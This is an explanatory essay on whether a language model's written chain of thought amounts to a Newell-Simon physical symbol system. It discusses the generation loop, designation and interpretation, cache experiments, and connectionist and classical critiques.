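# Is a language model's written reasoning a symbol system running on a neural network?

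## How a language model writes, and what Newell and Simon meant by a symbol

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next word is. By running repeatedly on its own output, it can produce an essay, a program or a mathematical proof. Current models usually write out intermediate steps before they answer a hard question, and the steps look much like a person's working on paper. But the model produces each word of that working by arithmetic on long lists of numbers. The process therefore has two descriptions, one in discrete words and one in continuous quantities, and researchers disagree about which one describes the reasoning.

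The terms of this disagreement date from the 1970s, when Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence who worked at Carnegie-Mellon University, proposed that general intelligence in both people and machines depends on a kind of machine they called a physical symbol system. The question is whether a language model's written steps form such a system, running on the neural network, or whether the symbols, if there are any, are somewhere else.

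### The generation loop

*Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), follows a model as it answers the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. Software first assembles a prompt by putting standing instructions (in this case, to be helpful and to answer concisely and correctly) before the user's question. It then splits the prompt into tokens. Each token is an item, usually a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary in which every item has an index number. The example prompt has 29 tokens. The word "and" occurs twice, so its index number, 326, does too.

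Next, the computer replaces each index number with a vector, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers learned for that token during training. Tokens with similar uses end up with similar vectors, so from here on the computation involves differences of degree. Each layer of the network computes new vectors from the ones it receives. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and one complete run from input to output is called a forward pass. The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, stay fixed while the model writes.

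At the end of the pass the network produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token *i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ)

Here *u*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary has only four words. Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

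The software then has to pick a token. Under greedy decoding it always takes the most probable one, here "all", so the same model given the same text will write the same continuation every time. Jurafsky and Martin note that people rarely run large models this way, because the text comes out generic and repetitive. The usual method is to divide all the scores by a number called the temperature, then draw a token at random according to the resulting probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. A temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally probable. Chance enters the loop only when the software draws the token, and whoever runs the model can reduce it or remove it.

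The chosen token goes onto the end of the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. Once "all" has been added, "the" becomes the most likely next token, with probability 0.77. In the Darwin example, the model writes "Charles", which then makes "Darwin" likely. The loop stops when the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response.

The weights do not change from one pass to the next. Only the text grows, along with the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results computed from the text. As Clawdemy's diagram of the loop shows, the computer reuses certain activations from earlier positions (the "keys" and "values") and computes new ones only for the latest token. Without the cache, it would have to process every earlier token again at each step. Information in these models flows from left to right, so later words never alter what the cache holds for earlier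 ones, and an engineer could delete the cache and rebuild it from the text. The cache saves computation but adds no information that the text and the weights lack. However, a later pass draws on the vectors computed for the earlier words as well as on the words themselves.

A pass can also reach back only as far as the context window allows. The window is the longest stretch of tokens the model can take in at once, now hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. Text outside it has no effect on the next token unless something puts that text back in.

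A chain of thought is the series of intermediate tokens that the loop produces before the model's answer. One of Jurafsky and Martin's examples is a school problem about a man who gives birds half a cup of seed every morning and every afternoon from December to February. The written solution adds 31, 31 and 28 to get 90 days, adds the two half cups to get one cup a day, and multiplies to get 90 cups. In 2022 researchers obtained such chains by putting worked examples in the prompt. Developers now train models to write them by default, largely by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check. The loop is the same as before. Once the model has written "90 days", those tokens are part of the input to every later pass, as if the user had typed them.

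Agents, which are language models that can call other programs, use the same loop. When the model writes a line such as "Search[Front Row]", an ordinary program outside the model, called the scaffold, runs the search and adds the result to the text. The model then continues writing.

### Physical symbol systems

*Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* is the printed version of the lecture Newell and Simon gave on receiving the 1975 Turing Award. They wanted to show that computer science makes discoveries about nature, and their main example was an account of what symbols are. They compared it to the cell doctrine in biology and the germ theory of disease, which are short, qualitative laws that identify what kind of thing a science should look for and leave the details to later work.

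In Newell and Simon's account, symbols are physical patterns. They combine into expressions, also called symbol structures, when they are physically related in some way, such as being side by side. A symbol system holds a collection of expressions, which changes over time as the system's processes create, modify, copy and destroy them. The system exists in a world of objects that includes more than its own expressions.

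Two definitions connect these parts. The first is designation. An expression designates an object if the system, given the expression, can "affect the object itself" or "behave in ways dependent on the object". For example, a memory address designates whatever is stored there, because a program that has the address can read or change the contents. The definition requires this kind of access to the object, but not understanding, resemblance or conscious meaning.

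A system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process when given the expression. For example, a computer interprets the line "add 2 and 3" if it responds by adding the numbers, but not if it only stores or prints the line.

In 1980 Newell tightened the first of these definitions by making designation relative to a particular process. *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems* (Augusto, 2021), a review of the two men's work, gives the later version: X designates Y for a process if, once the process has received X, what it does depends on Y. For example, a telephone number designates a particular telephone for the exchange that connects the call, but not for a program that counts digits. Anyone who claims that a token in a chain of thought designates something therefore needs to describe the process that takes the token as input.

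Designation also separates this notion of a symbol from the older one in logic. In Newell and Simon's history, logicians around 1900 treated proof as a game with meaningless marks and fixed rules. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s then showed that a machine could run from a description of another machine. The stored-program computers of the 1940s kept programs in the same memory as data, so a machine could operate on its own instructions. Designation arrived only in 1956 with list processing, in which a list could contain the address of another list, which contained further addresses. Colleagues kept asking which list finally held the data, and found it strange that there were only symbols designating other symbol structures. A physical symbol system therefore needs designation as well as discrete marks and rules for manipulating them, and Newell and Simon also set five further requirements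 of completeness and closure.

After defining a physical symbol system, Newell and Simon hypothesized that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action", and they explained each term.

- "Necessary" means that if a system shows general intelligence, analysis will reveal it to be a physical symbol system.
- "Sufficient" means that any such system, if large enough, is open to further organization that would make it generally intelligent. A payroll computer can qualify as a symbol system without being intelligent in the least.
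- "General intelligent action" means action with the scope of human action: in any real situation, and within some limits of speed and complexity, the system can behave in a way that suits its ends and adapts to what the environment demands.
- "Physical" means that the system obeys the laws of physics and that engineers could build one. It also signals that the term covers more than the symbols people use.

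Newell's *Physical symbol systems* (1980) defines symbols by their role inside a physical symbol system. It is therefore a hypothesis that everyday words and signs are symbols in this sense, and the words in a chain of thought are not symbols just because they are English.

Newell and Simon insisted that the hypothesis was empirical and could be false. They cited twenty years of programs that played chess, proved theorems or interpreted visual scenes as evidence for sufficiency. Their evidence for necessity came from psychology, where researchers had built symbol-manipulating models of human problem solving. Some of it came from records of people thinking aloud, which were the source of many mechanisms in their General Problem Solver, an early AI program. They also argued that no rival theory was specific enough to compete, but this is weaker support because a new theory could remove it.

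The hypothesis is stronger than the claim that a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does. A physical symbol system is an instance of a universal machine, which can carry out any computation that any machine can, given enough memory. But Newell and Simon also made a claim about architecture, that an intelligent machine actually works by holding and changing expressions, and solves problems by generating candidate structures and modifying them until one passes a test.

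### Levels, and the question

The question is whether the written reasoning itself is a symbol system. Language models also involve symbols in a trivial sense, because they run on computers, and Newell and Simon thought their symbol systems bore a strong family resemblance to every general-purpose computer. Those symbols are in the code that multiplies the model's matrices. Newell's idea of levels helps distinguish that code from the written reasoning.

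*The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1981) describes a computer as a stack of levels, with electronic devices at the bottom, then circuits, then logic, then the symbol level, which is the level of programs. Each level has a medium that it processes, components that do the processing, laws for assembling the components and laws for how the assembled system behaves. At the top of the logic level, the medium is strings of bits. At the symbol level, the medium is symbols and expressions, the components are memories and operations, and the system runs by interpreting expressions in sequence. One can describe each level without mentioning any other, which is why programmers need not know about circuits, but one can also reduce each level to the one below it. Newell treated both descriptions as essential and required them to agree. He also argued that whether a machine has a given level, such as the symbol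 level, is a matter of fact and not just a point of view, because most arrangements of electronic parts cannot be described as logic circuits and most logic systems cannot be described as symbol systems.

Newell proposed another level above the symbol level, the knowledge level. At this level, the system is an agent with goals, possible actions and a body, and its medium is knowledge. One law, the principle of rationality, governs its behaviour. If an agent knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Knowledge is whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that its behaviour follows from this law. No particular structure in the machine is the knowledge, so it can be right to say that an agent knows something before anyone has found where, or in what form, the machine holds it. The symbol system underneath supplies the knowledge only approximately, and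 Newell accepted that whole ranges of behaviour cannot be explained at the knowledge level.

A language model adds storeys that Newell's stack did not have. Conventional code carries out arithmetic, the arithmetic implements a network of continuous activations, and the network produces tokens. The code at the bottom of this pile belongs to an ordinary symbol level. The question is whether the tokens at the top make up another one, with expressions that designate and processes that interpret them, which a person could describe without mentioning the network, much as a programmer describes a program without mentioning circuits. There are five main views:

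- The generated text is itself the symbol system, and the network is the machinery that runs it.
- The text is a tool, like pencil and paper, for a processor that is "subsymbolic", meaning that it works on many numerical units below the level of words.
- The symbols are in the activations, and the text is an incomplete record of what happens there.
- The symbol system is the whole agent program, including the model, its stored text, its tools and the scaffold that connects them.
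- Written tokens are replaceable, because a model can reason by passing continuous vectors from one step to the next.

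## The view that the generated text is itself a symbol system

On this view, the tokens that a model writes are the expressions of a physical symbol system, and the network is the machinery that reads them and writes new ones. Little in the network's design suggests this. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts language models with Soar, a program for simulating human thought that Newell helped develop. Soar explicitly stores and manipulates symbols, while language models represent information as vectors, and nothing in their training directly rewards them for having internal symbols. Yet even the early model GPT-3 solved school mathematics problems by writing out steps that resemble human symbolic reasoning. We can test whether the steps only resemble such reasoning by using Newell and Simon's definitions.

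Take a model that multiplies 47 by 36 in writing and then checks the result with a calculator:

```
47 × 36
47 × 6 = 282
47 × 30 = 1410
Now add the two lines.
282 + 1410 = 1692
calculate(47 * 36)
1692
```

The user typed the first line and the model wrote the next five. The scaffold then ran the calculation and added the last line.

Generated text easily meets the simplest clauses of the definition. Tokens are distinct patterns, and side by side they form expressions such as "47 × 6 = 282". The collection of expressions grows over time as the model creates new ones and copies existing ones, as when it copied "282" from the second line to the fifth. Designation, interpretation and the five further requirements are harder to meet.

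### Designation

Designation is relative to a process, and the obvious process for "282" is the run of forward passes that writes the fifth line. Suppose someone stops the model after the third line, changes "282" to "292" and lets it continue. A model that uses its written working will then write 292 + 1410 = 1702, even though the question is unchanged. The calculator uses only the call, so it will still return 1692.

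In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained a small model to do long multiplication and to find the best path through a grid of numbers, writing out every step. They then replaced one intermediate number with a random one and compared the rest of the model's output with what a correct procedure would produce from the altered number. In one case, they changed a carry from 2 to 4 while the model was multiplying 8493 by 7. The model wrote 59471, the result of using the wrong carry, instead of 59451.

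The edits did not always have this effect, and they failed more often in multiplication than in the grid problem. In the most common failure, the model took a shortcut. For example, while the model was multiplying 7967 by 1000, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9. The model altered the next digit accordingly but then gave the same product as before, apparently by copying 7967 instead of assembling the digits it had just written. Those digits designated nothing for the process that wrote the product. So only some of the numbers in a trace designate, even within one calculation.

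A sceptic could also say that these edits show only that the model's behaviour depends on the token "282", whereas designation requires the behaviour to depend on what the token stands for. The phrase "the two lines" is a better example of designation. Editing the second line leaves the phrase unchanged but changes what the model writes after it, so the model's response to the phrase depends on the lines it refers to.

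Variable names work in the same way, and *Assign and Add* (2026) shows how a small network handles them. The input assigns numbers to variables, and the network must then add two of the variables. The network's first layer tags each number with the variable it belongs to. Its second layer matches the variables in the sum against these tags to find their numbers. The variable name gives access to a value stored elsewhere in the text, much as a memory address does in a conventional computer.

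### Interpretation

The instruction "Now add the two lines" designates a process, which the model carries out in the next line. But the model might have added the numbers without the instruction, because a sum usually follows two partial products. Changing "add" to "subtract" would test this. A model that interprets its own instruction will write 1410 − 282 = 1128, while one that is only continuing a familiar pattern will write 1692.

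Written instructions can be unnecessary. When Zhu and colleagues removed everything except numbers and mathematical symbols from their training examples, the resulting model multiplied as well as one trained on the full examples, and sometimes better. But their model had learned a single fixed procedure, so it didn't need instructions. A general-purpose model has to work out from the text which of many procedures to follow.

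*SymbolicAI* (2024) describes a programming framework that relies on this ability and takes its name from Newell and Simon's work. A programmer can write an expression such as "1" + "two". The language model interprets it, roughly as a computer interprets a line of code, and returns a new symbol, "3" or "three".

The scaffold, not the network, interprets the tool call in the sixth line. It needs exact syntax and does the same thing every time, whereas the network can follow a loosely worded instruction but may fail to follow a clear one. Without a scaffold, nothing would execute the sixth line. The model and its text can therefore interpret "add the two lines" by themselves, but the system interprets the tool call only if the scaffold is part of it.

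### The five further requirements

Newell and Simon considered all five of their further requirements important. The bare text, meaning the model and its context window with no files or scaffold, does well on some and badly on others.

Their first requirement is that a symbol may designate any expression. Mathematicians use this freedom when they write "let *x* be...". In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks on sequences in which every token was such a variable. Each sequence described a mathematical group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two. The tokens stood for different elements in each new sequence, so the networks could not succeed by memorizing what a token meant. They still answered almost perfectly, even for groups that were not in their training data. They had learned general methods, such as finding the same two elements in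 the opposite order and copying the answer, or identifying which token stood for the element that leaves others unchanged.

Models trained on ordinary text have a further difficulty, because their tokens already have meanings. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) tested models with instructions such as "Redefine π as 462", followed by a simple question that depended on the new value. Larger models did worse than smaller ones, and in more than half of the model families, the largest model did no better than chance. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) measured the conflict between old and new meanings. When a model was told that "letter" means "mouse", its probability of completing "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "letter" rose from 0% to 59%, and its probability of completing it with "mouse" fell from 18% to 2%.

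The best current models have almost overcome the problem. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) reused 1,244 questions from the 2023 test and found that GPT-6-astra followed the new definition 99.8% of the time, GPT-5.6-terra 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only 63.0%. The bare text of a strong model therefore meets the first requirement in practice. It does so because of training, whereas a memory address in a conventional computer has no usual meaning to overcome.

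The second requirement is that every process the machine can perform has some expression that designates it. English has phrases for most of the operations a model performs on text, such as adding, copying, sorting and translating. But it has none for most of what happens inside a forward pass, and no known sentence makes a network run one chosen part of itself. A defender can reply that the requirement concerns only processes at the symbol level, since programs do not name the switching of individual transistors either. That seems fair, but it does not show that the requirement is met, because a network may have learned routines that no phrase reliably triggers. This problem does not arise for a scaffold's tools, because its programmers give each one a name.

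Thirdly, the system must have processes for creating any expression and modifying it in arbitrary ways. Creation is straightforward because the softmax function gives every token a probability above zero, so a model that samples from all of them could in principle write any string that fits in its window. The text alone does not meet the requirement for modification. If the second line contains a mistake, the model can write a corrected version further down, but the old line stays in the input to every later pass. For many purposes a corrected copy is as good as a correction, and programs in some languages also usually make new copies instead of changing data in place. Even so, the later passes have to rely more on the new line than on the old one, which still takes up space.

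Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025) supplied the missing operation in *PENCIL*. Their model writes three special tokens, which mark the start of a piece of working, the start of its result and the end of the result. Once the third token appears, a fixed rule deletes the working and keeps the result. In the multiplication example, the model could work out that 7 × 6 is 42, carry the 4, add it to 24 and get 282, after which only "282" would remain. With this rule, a network with 25 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and a window of 2,048 tokens solved 97% of instances of Einstein's puzzle, a difficult logic puzzle. The model decides when to delete, but ordinary code outside the network does the deleting, so the text meets the third requirement only with the help of that code.

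The fourth requirement, stability, is that expressions continue to exist until the system explicitly modifies or deletes them. Text that can only grow is very stable, though this also makes it hard to modify. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical description in which the model, once its context window is full, has to drop the oldest token each time it adds a new one. This deletion is not part of any step in the reasoning. In the multiplication example, the question would be deleted first. The text alone is therefore stable only up to the length of the window. Beyond that, it needs files, or a scaffold that puts the lost text back.

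Finally, the system must be able to hold an "essentially unbounded" number of expressions. Zekri and colleagues show how far the text alone falls short of this in theory. A model with a vocabulary of *T* tokens and a window of *K* tokens has a finite number of possible states, about *T*ᴷ, and the current state determines the probabilities of the next one. With two tokens and a window of three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. For GPT-3, the number of possible transitions between states is about 10⁹⁶³².

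The fifth requirement concerns how much the system can hold at once, and the window sets a firm limit on that, however many different texts could fill it. Every real computer also has a finite memory, but its owner can add storage without changing the program, while a model's window is part of how its developers built and trained it. Files remove most of the difficulty, and *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) combines an external memory with the deletion rule from *PENCIL*. Without such help, the text alone fails the requirement on a strict reading. The proofs that language models are computationally universal, which a later section examines, have to get around the same limit.

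### The string as the complete state

The best argument for this view concerns what survives from one step to the next. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the generation loop as

*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ⊕ *M*(*S*ₖ)

where *S*ₖ is the string of tokens after *k* steps, *M* is the model, and ⊕ means adding the new token to the end. If the software draws tokens at random, one can treat the random numbers as part of the input to *M*. In this description, the string is all that one step passes on to the next.

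Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and in each interval they can read the board and add one word. Anything they will need later has to go on the board. A person doing sums on paper, by contrast, also remembers what they were doing. If the model has no such memory, any symbols that persist through its reasoning must be in the text, or the network must be able to work them out again from the text.

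A language model can run without its key-value cache, which looks like a counterexample because it stores activations from one step to the next. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the cache from six models, with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters, and made them recompute everything at each step. Under greedy decoding, each model produced exactly the same 30 tokens with and without the cache.

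Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, got a very different result. They gave school mathematics problems to three models, let each write up to 128 tokens, and found that the text generated with the cache always differed at some point from the text generated without it, even under greedy decoding. The texts differed because the two methods add numbers in different orders, and at the 16-bit precision used in the tests, rounding can make (*a* + *b*) + *c* differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). That can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen, after which the texts diverge. When the researchers switched to 32-bit precision, the models chose the same tokens with and without the cache.

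Rounding errors in a cache can by themselves change which token a model chooses. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports an experiment on a small model that wrote different answers to 59 prompts depending on which of two 16-bit number formats it used. Giving one version the other's cache switched its choice of token in 47.5% of those cases.

These results do not contradict Qasim and colleagues' proof, which assumes that the recomputation performs its operations in the same order. But they mean that the string is the complete state only if the exact method of calculation is also fixed. This qualification is small, because Chodavarapu and Xu found that the discrepancy is the same every time on the same hardware. Someone who lost the cache could therefore restore it, errors included, by repeating the original procedure on the same string.

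A more serious limit is that the string can determine a result without stating it. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied a two-layer network that multiplies four-digit numbers without writing out the steps. They trained it on examples with written steps, gradually removing the steps until only the question and answer were left. It reached 100% accuracy, while a network trained only on questions and answers got less than 1% right.

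They found that the successful network still computed partial products. Its first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the products in the activations at earlier tokens, and its second layer retrieved them when computing a digit of the answer. For the hundreds digit, for example, it retrieved three products and the information needed to compute the carry. The tokens at those positions were only digits of the question, digits of the answer already written, or punctuation, and the partial products appeared nowhere in the text.

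The same could happen when the model multiplies 47 by 36. By the time it has written "282", its activations might already contain 1410 or even 1692. In the later lines, the model would then be writing down results it had already computed, and rebuilding a deleted cache would mean repeating that hidden arithmetic.

Simon's 1978 distinction between informational and computational equivalence, which Augusto describes, applies here. Two representations are informationally equivalent if each can be constructed from the other without loss. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, extracting the same information from either takes about the same amount of work. Given the weights, the string alone and the string with its cache are informationally equivalent but not computationally equivalent, because a partial product that is ready for use in the cache takes further computation to get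 from the string. The argument from complete state therefore establishes that the text is the only memory that has to survive, but not that the important intermediate results are written in it.

Levy and colleagues go further and argue that the words may not have the same meaning in the model's computation as they do for a reader. They imagine a program that computes each Catalan number (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and so on) from the ones before it, but adds 10 when it writes a number down and subtracts 10 when it reads it back. The program would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and still work correctly. A language model could likewise write "292" for the first partial product and treat it as 282 from then on.

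This would make the reasoning harder for people to follow, but the text could still be a symbol system, because on Newell's definition "292" would designate 282 for that model. Experiments with corrupted traces, discussed later, provide evidence about whether models use such private codes.

### Whether the tokens designate only for readers

A more familiar objection is that tokens have meaning only to the people who read them, so "282" is a number only because people take it for one. The objection goes back to the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a person in a room following a rule book to exchange tokens marked with Chinese characters for other such tokens. The person knows no Chinese, so the tokens mean nothing to them, even if the replies look sensible from outside. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad later asked how the meaning of symbols could be intrinsic to the system, "rather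 than just parasitic on the meanings in our ...". *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) applies the problem to language models and argues that meaning requires a connection to information outside the tokens and their relations to one another.

The reply is that Newell and Simon defined designation by what the system does, without mentioning a reader. Changing "282" to "292" changes the sum even if no one reads the text. The definition also covers things outside the text. In a passage that Augusto quotes, Newell explains that an expression designates an entity if the system creates the expression in a way that depends on the entity, and a later process uses the expression to make its own behavior depend on the entity. Suppose a scaffold adds a thermometer reading to the text, and the model turns on the heating when the reading is low. The reading then designates the temperature,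 and no person has to interpret it.

I think this reply answers the claim that the tokens designate nothing for the system, but not everything Searle and Harnad had in mind.

Searle was asking about understanding, which the definition deliberately leaves out. A word such as "Paris" in a chain of thought with no tools is also a less clear case than the thermometer. The model's use of the word does depend on the city, but only because people who knew about Paris wrote the model's training text. That dependence may satisfy Newell's account as worded, but it is also the sort of borrowed meaning Harnad objected to.

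### Rosenbloom's revision

The text alone fails some of the classical requirements for a symbol system, but those requirements are open to revision. *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (Rosenbloom, 2023) argues that the original hypothesis has become harder to defend, both in its claim that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence and in its claim that they are necessary. Symbol systems may be sufficient in principle, because they are universal and can simulate numerical methods. But numerical methods have done better on so many tasks that the record of purely symbolic programs is no longer good evidence for sufficiency. Simulation may also be too slow if a mind needs statistical and symbolic processing on the same time scale. The success of neural networks more directly challenges the claim that symbol systems are necessary.

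Rosenbloom responds by reducing the definition of a symbol to a minimum. A symbol is an atom, or placeholder, that is indivisible and distinct from other atoms. It no longer has to combine into expressions, designate something or designate a process that the system can carry out. It can also have numbers attached, which makes it a hybrid symbol. Rosenbloom's new hypothesis is that "hybrid symbol systems are necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action".

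Neural networks count as hybrid symbol systems under this definition. Rosenbloom's example is a small network that takes in one word and produces another. Each input node is a symbol, and its activation is the number attached to it. Together the input nodes form a vector that designates a word. Each link designates the process of multiplying the incoming activation by the link's weight. Researchers more often consider single nodes to be below the level of symbols, and look for symbols only in patterns across many nodes.

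A written chain of thought passes this test easily. Its tokens are distinct, the model treats each as a unit, and they combine freely. Rosenbloom himself calls the flexible composition in the output of generative networks "quite compelling". The finite context window and the model's inability to erase what it has written would not disqualify the text, although both affect whether it is universal.

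The network also meets this definition, so the definition cannot settle whether the text or the network is the symbol system. It also makes the hypothesis much harder to refute, since almost any machine that processes information has distinguishable parts with quantities attached. Rosenbloom's optional properties are more useful for comparing the two levels. In the example network, the nodes in the middle layers designate only fixed arithmetic operations. The tokens of a written multiplication can designate other lines, newly defined variables and instructions that the model then carries out, so they are much closer to what Newell and Simon meant by symbols.

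## The view that words are a tool used by a subsymbolic processor

On this view, the written steps are symbols, but the network that reads and writes them works by recognizing and completing patterns and is not itself a symbol system. Writing helps the network the way paper helps a person with a sum too long to do in their head.

### Long multiplication as pattern recognition

The idea comes from connectionism, the study of networks made of many simple numerical units. In 1986, the connectionists David Rumelhart, Paul Smolensky, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton asked how people can do logic and mathematics if the brain is a network that settles into an interpretation of its input without applying rules of logic.

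Their example was 343 × 822. Few people can see the product at a glance, but someone who has learned to write one number above the other can see that the first step is to put a 6 under the 3 and the 2. Writing the 6 changes what is on the page, and the person can then see the next step. Long multiplication is a series of these steps, each an act of perception followed by a mark on paper.

The four argued that multiplying without paper is not a counterexample. In their view, mental arithmetic is mostly imagined paper arithmetic, and people can do it because they first learned with real marks.

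A language model's generation loop fits this account closely, with the text as the page, each forward pass as a glance and each new token as a mark. The fit is worse in that a person without a pencil can still see, hear and move, whereas a text-only model has no input or output except tokens, so text is more like its whole environment than like a pencil.

### The intuitive processor and the conscious rule interpreter

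Two years later, Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) developed the idea into a theory of two processors. Both are virtual machines, which exist because of how an underlying machine is organized, the way a calculator app exists on a phone.

The conscious rule interpreter follows rules stated in language. A physics student uses it to work through a problem line by line from the rule that energy is conserved. Language suits stating rules because many people can read the same rule, check whether someone has applied it properly, and use it with hardly any experience of the subject.

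The intuitive processor does nearly everything else, including seeing, moving, speaking fluently and sensing how to attack a familiar kind of problem. Researchers in symbolic AI had assumed that it also runs on rules, only unconsciously, and that its symbols mean roughly what ordinary words mean. Smolensky rejected both assumptions. His subsymbolic hypothesis is that the intuitive processor is a "subconceptual connectionist dynamical system", and that it "does not admit a complete, formal, and precise conceptual-level description". It has three parts:

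- The state of the processor at any moment is a list of numbers, one for each unit. A differential equation determines how they change. The connection strengths are parameters in that equation, and they are the processor's knowledge.
- A concept such as "coffee" is a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns.
- A description in terms of concepts will generally leave something out, or be informal, or be only approximately right. A complete, formal and precise description has to be about the units.

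A forward pass is similar to this, but not identical. The activations are lists of numbers and the weights hold what the network has learned, but the pass goes through a fixed number of layers instead of following a differential equation. That difference is probably minor, since Smolensky regarded the step-by-step models of the 1980s as simulations of continuous ones.

In this theory, the rule interpreter runs on the same network as intuition. The network must first learn a language. It can then store sentences as patterns of activity, including rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". When the condition holds, part of the stored pattern is already active, and the network fills in the rest and carries out the action it describes. The network retrieves rules one at a time, so the processing is serial, although nothing in the network's design requires this. With practice, the network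 acquires connections that lead directly from the problem to the answer, and these produce the answer before the network can retrieve the first rule.

In 1988 this was only a plan, because no network could handle language well enough. Language models can, and some of what they do resembles parts of the plan. An instruction such as "Now add the two lines" works as a rule on paper, which Smolensky allowed as an alternative to a rule in memory. The small network that Bai and colleagues trained to multiply also went through something like the predicted transition from written steps to hidden ones, but only because the researchers gradually removed the written steps.

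Smolensky also expected a symbolic program to describe a network with reasonable precision when the network follows explicit rules, but only roughly when it works by intuition. Even the choice of which rule to apply is intuitive in his theory. He imagined a network writing a mathematical proof, with intuition proposing steps and the rule interpreter checking them. If a language model works like this, its proof can be an exact symbolic object even though no set of rules fully explains why the model wrote one step rather than another.

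### Language as a tool: Dennett, Clark and two recent proposals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the idea its best-known form in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). The brain's hardware is parallel, but people often seem to have one thought at a time, as a serial computer performs one operation at a time. Dennett explained this by arguing that culture, and above all language, gives people habits of talking to themselves. He thought these habits amount to a serial virtual machine running on hardware that evolved for other purposes.

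A language model also combines parallel and serial processing, but in its case engineers built the serial bottleneck. Each pass does many computations at once, while the generation loop adds only one token at a time. The model did learn from human text how to use a series of tokens, for example by splitting a problem into parts.

Another philosopher, Andy Clark, asked what words do for a brain that works by completing patterns. According to Buckner's *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Clark's answer is that words help the brain remember, reduce a messy scene to the properties that matter, keep to a plan, adopt other people's solutions, direct attention, and hold an idea steady while revising it. Clark compares words to mangrove seeds, which can take root in shallow water and collect soil until an island forms. Similarly, a word can come first and a concept can form around it.

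Buckner proposes using a language model as the inner speech of a larger agent, with other networks for functions such as vision, memory and movement. He calls this "Smolensky's Dream", because the language model would supply the rule interpreter that connectionists could not build in 1988. One of his examples is a Google robot that had to put colored blocks into bowls of a different color. One network described the scene, the language model wrote a plan, and another network reported whether each move had worked, all by adding words to the same text. When the researchers made a block too heavy to lift and hinted that this was why the move had failed, the model proposed looking for a lighter one.

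The robot shows that words can coordinate several subsymbolic networks. It is less informative about an ordinary chain of thought, in which a single network writes and uses the words. Buckner also warns against treating inner speech as the only medium of reasoning. In one study he describes, people who reported little inner speech did worse on tasks involving rhyme and verbal memory, but not significantly worse on task switching.

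In *Language and Thought*, Rothschild (2024) uses language models to test Dennett's later speculation (1996) that a mind with language may be so different from one without it that we should not call them both minds. Rothschild compares language models with AI systems that learned from images, video or games, and argues that only the language models reason well across many subjects, such as physical objects, numbers and other agents' goals.

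His explanation is that language leaves out irrelevant detail. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store, while a poor-quality 15-second video of the theft takes about 12 million. Most of the information in the video doesn't help predict what will happen next. A network that predicts words also has far fewer possibilities to choose from than one that predicts video frames.

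This is a good argument that language affects what a network can learn, but it only indirectly supports the view that words are a tool, because Rothschild compares what different systems learned from, not what they write while solving a problem. In the 2026 version of the paper, he does say that models trained to reason in writing support his conclusions. He also points out that a language model learns many facts about the world along with the language, so the comparison cannot show how much of the benefit comes from language itself.

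### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

The most influential criticism of connectionism, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, also dates from 1988. It defends what they called the classical view of the mind. On this view, mental representations have parts, and the meaning of the whole depends on what the parts mean and how they fit together. Mental processes, on the same view, respond to this structure.

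They illustrated the difference with two machines that infer A from "A & B". The classical machine writes P whenever an expression of the form P & Q appears on its tape, however complicated P is. Given "(A or B or C) & (D or E or F)", it writes "(A or B or C)". The connectionist machine has a node labeled "A & B" that, when active, excites a connected node labeled "A". It reaches the same answer, but the node for "A & B" does not contain the node for "A". Changing the symbols on the tape would change what the classical machine does, but changing the node labels would not affect the connectionist machine, because the labels are only for people reading the diagram.

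Fodor and Pylyshyn then argued that thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that Susan loves John can also think that John loves Susan. The classical view explains this by holding that both thoughts are built from the same parts by the same rules. If a network has a separate node for each thought, there is no reason to expect that a thinker who can have one can also have the other.

McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* states the standard form of the dilemma this creates for connectionists. If connectionism cannot explain systematic thought, it is not an adequate theory of how the mind is organized. But if it explains systematic thought by building a classical system out of numerical units, it only describes the hardware that system runs on and is not an alternative to the classical view.

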